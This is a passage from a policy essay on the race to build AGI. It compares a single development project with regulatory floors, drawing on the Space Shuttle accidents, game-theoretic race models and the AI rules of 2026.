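Another argument in the comments favours a single project even if its safety share stays the same. Every project that builds AGI risks producing a misaligned system, and one such system could cause a catastrophe. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one project does is 23%. More projects also give a thief more targets. In the commenter's made-up example, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, the chance falls to 33% for each, but the chance of robbing at least one rises to 70%.

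These totals depend on the failures being independent. If all five projects use the same flawed method, they will tend to fail together, and five projects are hardly riskier than one. A lone developer also takes the risk again with each new generation of its system, so five generations with an independent 5% risk each carry the same 23% total risk.

People who favored having several projects replied that more attempts also mean more chances of success. One responsible company could find a reliable alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, which would push every developer to take more care. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. One defender of several projects thought that a single good project currently matters more than a single bad one, but that this could reverse once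 AI can design world-ending weapons. Another commenter thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle shows how an operator can neglect safety even when it doesn't fear being overtaken. From 1982 the Shuttle was the main launch vehicle for the US government's military and civil missions. It also competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch private satellites, until NASA gave up that business in 1986. The Cold War ended a few years later, so NASA in the 1990s is the closest match to a lone developer.

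The first of the Shuttle's two fatal accidents happened on January 28, 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA had cut back its safety organisation after declaring the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, safety staff numbers fell as flights increased. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. From the tenth mission on, more than half of the flights had O-ring damage in the same type of joint, but nobody analysed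 the trend.

The pressure on NASA came from its own schedule, its promises to customers and a "can-do" attitude that made it reluctant to turn down work. The commission found no evidence that outsiders had pressed it to launch Challenger that day. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. It also put off buying spare parts to save money, so Challenger needed about 300 parts and technicians had to take 45 of them from other orbiters.

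The United States relied on the Shuttle as its main launch vehicle, which "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate", according to the recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Presidential Commission Recommendations*. A lone AI developer could face similar pressure, because anyone who wanted a better model would have to wait for that developer to build it.

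After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that the office never received the direct authority over all safety work that the commission had recommended. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another crew of seven. The board traced this loss partly to the end of the Cold War. Without Soviet competition, NASA could not persuade politicians to increase its budget, yet it kept its ambitious plans and looked for savings. The Shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

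| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA's own employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA headquarters staff (included in the row above) | 120 | 12 | −90% |

These figures do not count safety staff separately, but the number of NASA's own engineers, who had double-checked contractors' work, fell fastest. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended cutting the safety and quality organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's independent safety panel warned that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

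The closest measure of a safety share in the board's figures is spending on upgrades, which included safety improvements. It fell from the equivalent of 12% of the Shuttle budget in 1994 to 6% in 1999. After two close calls on a single flight in 1999 prompted a safety review, it rose to almost 12% by 2002. But NASA then cut its five-year upgrade plan from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion, mainly to cover rising operating costs.

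NASA also faced a political deadline. The International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House treated its completion as a test of whether NASA could manage large projects. The board's report said that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation", and that managers brushed aside doubts about launching a key part of the station by its due date of February 19, 2004 (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). The board's chair, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

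### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between NASA and a lone AI developer is funding. NASA had to run the Shuttle on a shrinking budget, whereas spending on AI is growing rapidly and a lone developer could sell to every customer in the market. It would probably not need to cut safety staff to save money unless it depended on a legislature for funding.

A lone AI developer might also have more to lose from a catastrophe, but self-interest gives little protection when managers underestimate the danger. NASA had a great deal to lose too: its safety panel said in 1995 that one more accident would end the Shuttle program, yet NASA kept cutting staff.

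NASA also had a chance to learn from its mistakes. After Challenger, it stopped flying for 32 months while it redesigned the boosters, but a developer that lost control of a superhuman AI might not get that chance. NASA's engineers also knew which checks they were giving up, while nobody yet knows which checks would make a superhuman AI safe.

The Shuttle's history also cannot show that a rival would have made NASA safer. The commission praised the Apollo program's thorough procedures, which NASA followed during its race with the Soviet Union, but Apollo at its peak also had a much larger share of the federal budget. Even so, three astronauts died in a fire during an Apollo ground test in 1967.

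### Other sources of haste, and rules against them

Neither Hastings-Woodhouse nor Forethought's international plan sets a safety share. Both rely mostly on rules about who must approve a decision.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes countering political deadlines with a board of technical experts that has legal authority from Congress. The project's teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that each step was safe before they started training a large model, used it internally or gave it access to new systems. NASA did the reverse before the Challenger disaster, when it required a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The board could refuse to meet a deadline, but Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president choose its members and the Senate confirm them, as with US nuclear safety boards. This would limit the board's independence, because the politicians who set a deadline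 could also choose the people meant to resist it.

Impatience for AI's benefits is harder to remove, because Forethought's plan pays members a share of the profits. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, require two thirds of votes and the agreement of two thirds of founding members, but every member has a financial reason to vote to deploy. A paper summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Members could then enjoy many of the benefits while they waited for the rest, but the paper's author is unsure whether developers can separate the two kinds of capability.

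To protect safety work from officials' budget cuts, a charter would need to guarantee it both a fixed share of compute and money and a minimum amount. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA must pay for any overspending on the space station from its human space flight budget, in which the Shuttle was the only other large program. A rule against moving safety money elsewhere would have protected the Shuttle's upgrades. But a fixed share would not prevent losses when the whole budget shrinks. If safety gets 10% of a $4 billion budget and officials cut that budget by 40%, safety funding falls from $400 million to $240 million. A minimum amount alone would soon become trivial in a fast-growing project, as OpenAI's promise to Superalignment would have done.

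Such a rule would also need a strict definition of safety work and auditors to enforce it, since a project could otherwise meet its target by relabelling product testing as safety work. Forethought's draft treaty does not list the safety budget among the major decisions that need a supermajority, so a simple majority could cut it, and the United States alone would have 52% of the votes. The treaty does require a supermajority to approve a responsible scaling policy, which could include a minimum safety share.

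Even a safety share that is well protected from cuts may be too small, and officials may not be able to tell. In the mid-1990s GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that NASA had considered safety adequately in its cuts up to then. But nobody could measure the Shuttle's safety directly, so NASA could not easily know how much more it could safely cut.

Charter rules are weakest against leaders who believe the danger is small. In 1994 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, and that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a training run, with senior approval needed to extend the pause. Leaders would then have to hear the warnings, but they might still not believe them. The choice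 of board members would matter just as much, because people with general expertise in AI may not know about its risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

A lone developer could still race if it wrongly believed it had a rival. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had been a major reason for their lack of caution. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes separating the people who assess foreign progress from those who build the AI, since the builders might exaggerate a threat to justify moving faster.

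### When freedom from rivals would raise the safety share

Without rivals, a developer could more easily afford a higher safety share, but whoever controls the budget must also want one, or answer to people who do. They must be able to keep the money for safety when another part of the project overspends, and to miss a deadline when the evidence of safety is too weak. Since no competitor would be looking for faults, the project would need inspectors whom its managers cannot overrule or dismiss. As Stephen Turcotte of the Columbia board put it, in a remark reported by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Safety researchers must also have useful work to do with the extra compute, or the share will rise without making the system much safer.

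In the 1990s NASA had capable engineers and plenty of useful safety work for them to do, but it met few of the other conditions. A lone AI developer in the same position could leave its safety share unchanged, or let it fall after several years without an accident. It might still be safer than a competing developer if it moved more slowly. A charter could secure the budget, the inspectors and the right to miss a deadline, but only if the people who wrote it already took the danger seriously enough to include them.

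## Rules for every developer as an alternative to a single project

A single project has no rivals, so it can be cautious without falling behind. A law can have the same effect while leaving rivals in place if it sets a minimum safety requirement for every developer in a market, called a regulatory floor. A developer doesn't fall behind by bearing a cost that its competitors also bear.

### How a floor changes the race

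In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, the leader was 0.2 ahead, enmity was 0.5, and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, which left a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose a law requires both teams to choose at least 0.6. The follower can no longer win by dropping below that level, so the leader can use its whole lead for safety, choosing almost 0.8 and still finishing first. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%.

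The law fails if it binds only the leader. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower's payoff is then almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing. The chance of disaster is slightly above 60%, no better than without the law, and the unregulated team wins. Amodei has the same worry about voluntary standards. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wrote that even if most frontier companies were careful, a single exception could endanger everyone.

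A minimum safety standard therefore has to cover every serious rival. Inspectors must also be able to check compliance, since a developer that secretly breaks the rule gains as much as one the rule does not cover. Even a rule that everyone obeys achieves little if it targets the wrong thing.

### Requiring more safety work or less speed

Gan's three-way race can be used to compare two kinds of rule. One makes every developer give more compute to safety, and the other limits how much each gives to capability research. The figures come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

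| Rule for all three developers | Safety share | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Double the safety share | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Raise the safety share fivefold | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Limit capability research to 10% | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| Limit capability research to 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Limit capability research to the coordinated level | 5% | 0.06% | 6% |

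When the law raises the safety share, developers do more capability research. Safety research has already removed some of the danger, so they gain less from each month of delay. By Gan's formulas, a safety share of 25% would have lowered the probability to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining danger comes from the short takeoff period, about 16 months, which gives safety research little time to work.

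The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because it has them put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research. That leaves none for serving customers, which no real company could afford. Even so, limiting capability research to 10% of compute achieves slightly more than raising the safety share fivefold, and it leaves most compute available for earning revenue.

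One developer acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Under Gan's contest formula, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, so it would have a strong reason to abandon the policy. If the prize were smaller relative to the businesses its rivals keep whether or not they win, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

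Gan's developer keeps to its slow pace whatever happens, so it gives up more than it would under most forms of restraint. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited unilateral pause, in which a company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. In Gan's contest, a developer that finished three months late would still have a 28% chance of the prize. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause only if others do is always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. A short pause could therefore help to start an agreement but, judging by Gan's figures, could not replace one.

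### When regulation helps and when it slows harmless work

Some rules make developers do what they would have done anyway, and others stop them from taking risks worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, work out when each happens. In their model, developers race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If the final prize is near and far larger than any income along the way, two thresholds matter:

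1. **When developers are better off if all are safe.** Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
2. **When safety spreads without a rule.** A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Safety therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

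If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety anyway, so a rule changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, all of them would gain from safety but unsafe development spreads, so a rule helps. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk, and a rule only slows them down.

The paid race described earlier used the same speed advantage, and its caps of 10%, 60% and 90% fall into the three ranges. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, so real behaviour may change less sharply than the thresholds imply. The thresholds also apply only when the prize is near. When it is far off, income along the way matters more, and safe developers often do well without a rule. Han and colleagues find some conditions in which society would benefit from encouraging more risk.

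These conclusions are based only on the developers' own payoffs. In the model, regulation does harm when the chance of a setback is 20%. That result is reasonable if a setback ruins one company's product, but not if it is a disaster for everyone else. The model is therefore a better argument against strict rules for ordinary AI products than against rules for frontier models.

The model also includes a simple regulator, which catches an unsafe developer with some probability and takes away its income for that round. That probability affects neither threshold, because one round's income is trivial compared with the prize. A fine that is small relative to the prize would not change behaviour either.

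### The rules in late 2026

Several rules already apply to frontier developers or soon will.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers who supply the EU; the strictest duties apply to the most capable models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
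| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
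| US pre-release review | Developers who agree to take part | Give the government early access to new models | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

All five add to the cost of building a frontier model, but none limits how fast a developer may advance its capabilities. The EU's duties come closest, since a developer may have to delay a release to reduce a risk, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The two state laws mostly require disclosure. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

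The fines are small compared with what a developer could gain by moving faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of that spending. For a company worth 20 times its annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be 0.15% of its value. In Gan's race, a developer loses about 2.75% from a month's delay. Losing access to the European market would hurt a developer far more than the fine.

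The US review is officially voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", calls the result a licensing system in practice. The threat of a forced withdrawal is much larger than any fine in the table. But the framework was still confidential in September, when advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A developer that cannot see the terms cannot tell whether its rivals face the same ones, so the framework gives it little assurance that it won't fall behind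 by being cautious.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on September 29. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary but "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

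In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up. Making the Accord's four layers compulsory, which its text mentions as an option, would not change that. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more or better safety work. Gan's results on higher safety shares suggest a limit to that benefit, but the model does not cover how well auditors and board committees would do their jobs.

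### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model each time they started to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
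3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give them access much like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. As Parekh summarises it, models that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

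The first three principles would add to every developer's costs, and the last two would limit speed. The first three could also slow a company if the government used its power to block a model. By Gan's reasoning, the last two could do the most to weaken the race, because they reduce what a developer can gain by rushing.

Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability would give companies a reason to do more than the law requires, at least to prevent ordinary accidents.

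Congress may take up some of these ideas after Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton quotes two public policy professors who disagree about their chances. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety.

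### Objections to the speed limits

Critics who want a slower race argue that the proposed waiting period is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

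At the rate Gan uses, four more months of safety research at the start of the takeoff period would remove about 30% of later danger, compared with 64% for a year. Amodei's goal was an extra year or two. An agency could lengthen the wait, so this is an objection more to the size of the limit than to having one.

A limit on research compute might achieve more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that holding capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think even that would probably not be enough, and would use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour the compute limit over a waiting period but would ideally combine them, since the limit slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-lasting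 effects.

A different problem with the fifth principle is that someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to let development continue, auditors could approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Vague standards would also let regulators favour some companies over others. And a thief could steal a company's methods even if the company never deployed the resulting model.

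Westover therefore prefers limits on inputs, such as a six-month wait or a cap on research compute, which inspectors can enforce without judging whether a model is safe. Such limits are crude because they slow careful and careless companies equally, but they are better suited to the present, when nobody can reliably measure the difference between the two. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, though the decisions are difficult, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the risk to the public.

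Every version of these rules depends on inspection. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade nearly any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a waiting period, which does not mention compute, would require auditors to know how the company was using all its chips. Companies have not yet shown that they can account for this use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody develops a workable one in time.

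### Floors and a single project compared

In Gan's model, a common rule and a lone developer lead to the same pace and the same risk. Weaker versions of the two policies also have similar results. The probability of catastrophe is 52% if three developers are limited to 10% capability research and 53% if the three merge into two. The case for one policy over the other therefore depends mostly on factors outside the model.

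A single project has a cost advantage because it needs to do safety research only once, while companies under a minimum safety standard may each pay for the same research. Testing and reporting rules also burden small companies more than large ones, though a law limited to frontier developers would exempt most of them. A minimum standard could avoid some of the duplicated research if it required companies to share their safety findings. It would also keep several teams trying different approaches.

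The two approaches are harder to compare on enforcement. Inspectors of several companies have to separate permitted from forbidden research inside each one, whereas a ban on all frontier training outside a single project is simpler to state. But that ban is also a rule for every developer, and officials would have to search for hidden computing centres to enforce it. Inside the project, they would have the same problem as NASA's safety staff, who had to restrain an organisation that their own government depended on. A regulator of several companies can compare them, and can stop one without stopping all frontier development.

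Neither policy binds developers in countries that reject it. Amodei would combine US rules with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead in AI compute to slow down, with about nine times as much as China. If three US companies shared that compute equally and China put all of its own into one project, each US company would still have three times as much as the Chinese project. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that a US slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

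These arguments support a limited delay. The many years of slower development that Lifland considers necessary would probably require an agreement with China, even if the US had only a single project. An international project that included China would remove the rivalry, but its members would first have to agree on far more than the pace of development, including who would own and control the result.

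Compared with a single project, a legal minimum for every developer leaves more room for companies to do better than the law requires. Parekh reported that in November Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. No law required this, and Anthropic still had competitors. Such a step would be less risky if those competitors had to meet a legal minimum. A single project could also exceed its charter's minimum, but no competitor would feel pressure to match it and no customer could reward it by switching.

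The largest difference is who holds power. A single project would put the most capable AI under one management, which was Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for opposing a merger of the Western projects. A floor keeps several owners, each with a reason to resist domination by the others. But a regulator that can block any model also has great power, and could use it to help favoured companies or punish critics. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that abuse, and a fixed waiting period would leave the regulator little discretion to misuse. Because the regulator would not own the models, whoever captured it would not automatically control the most powerful AI.
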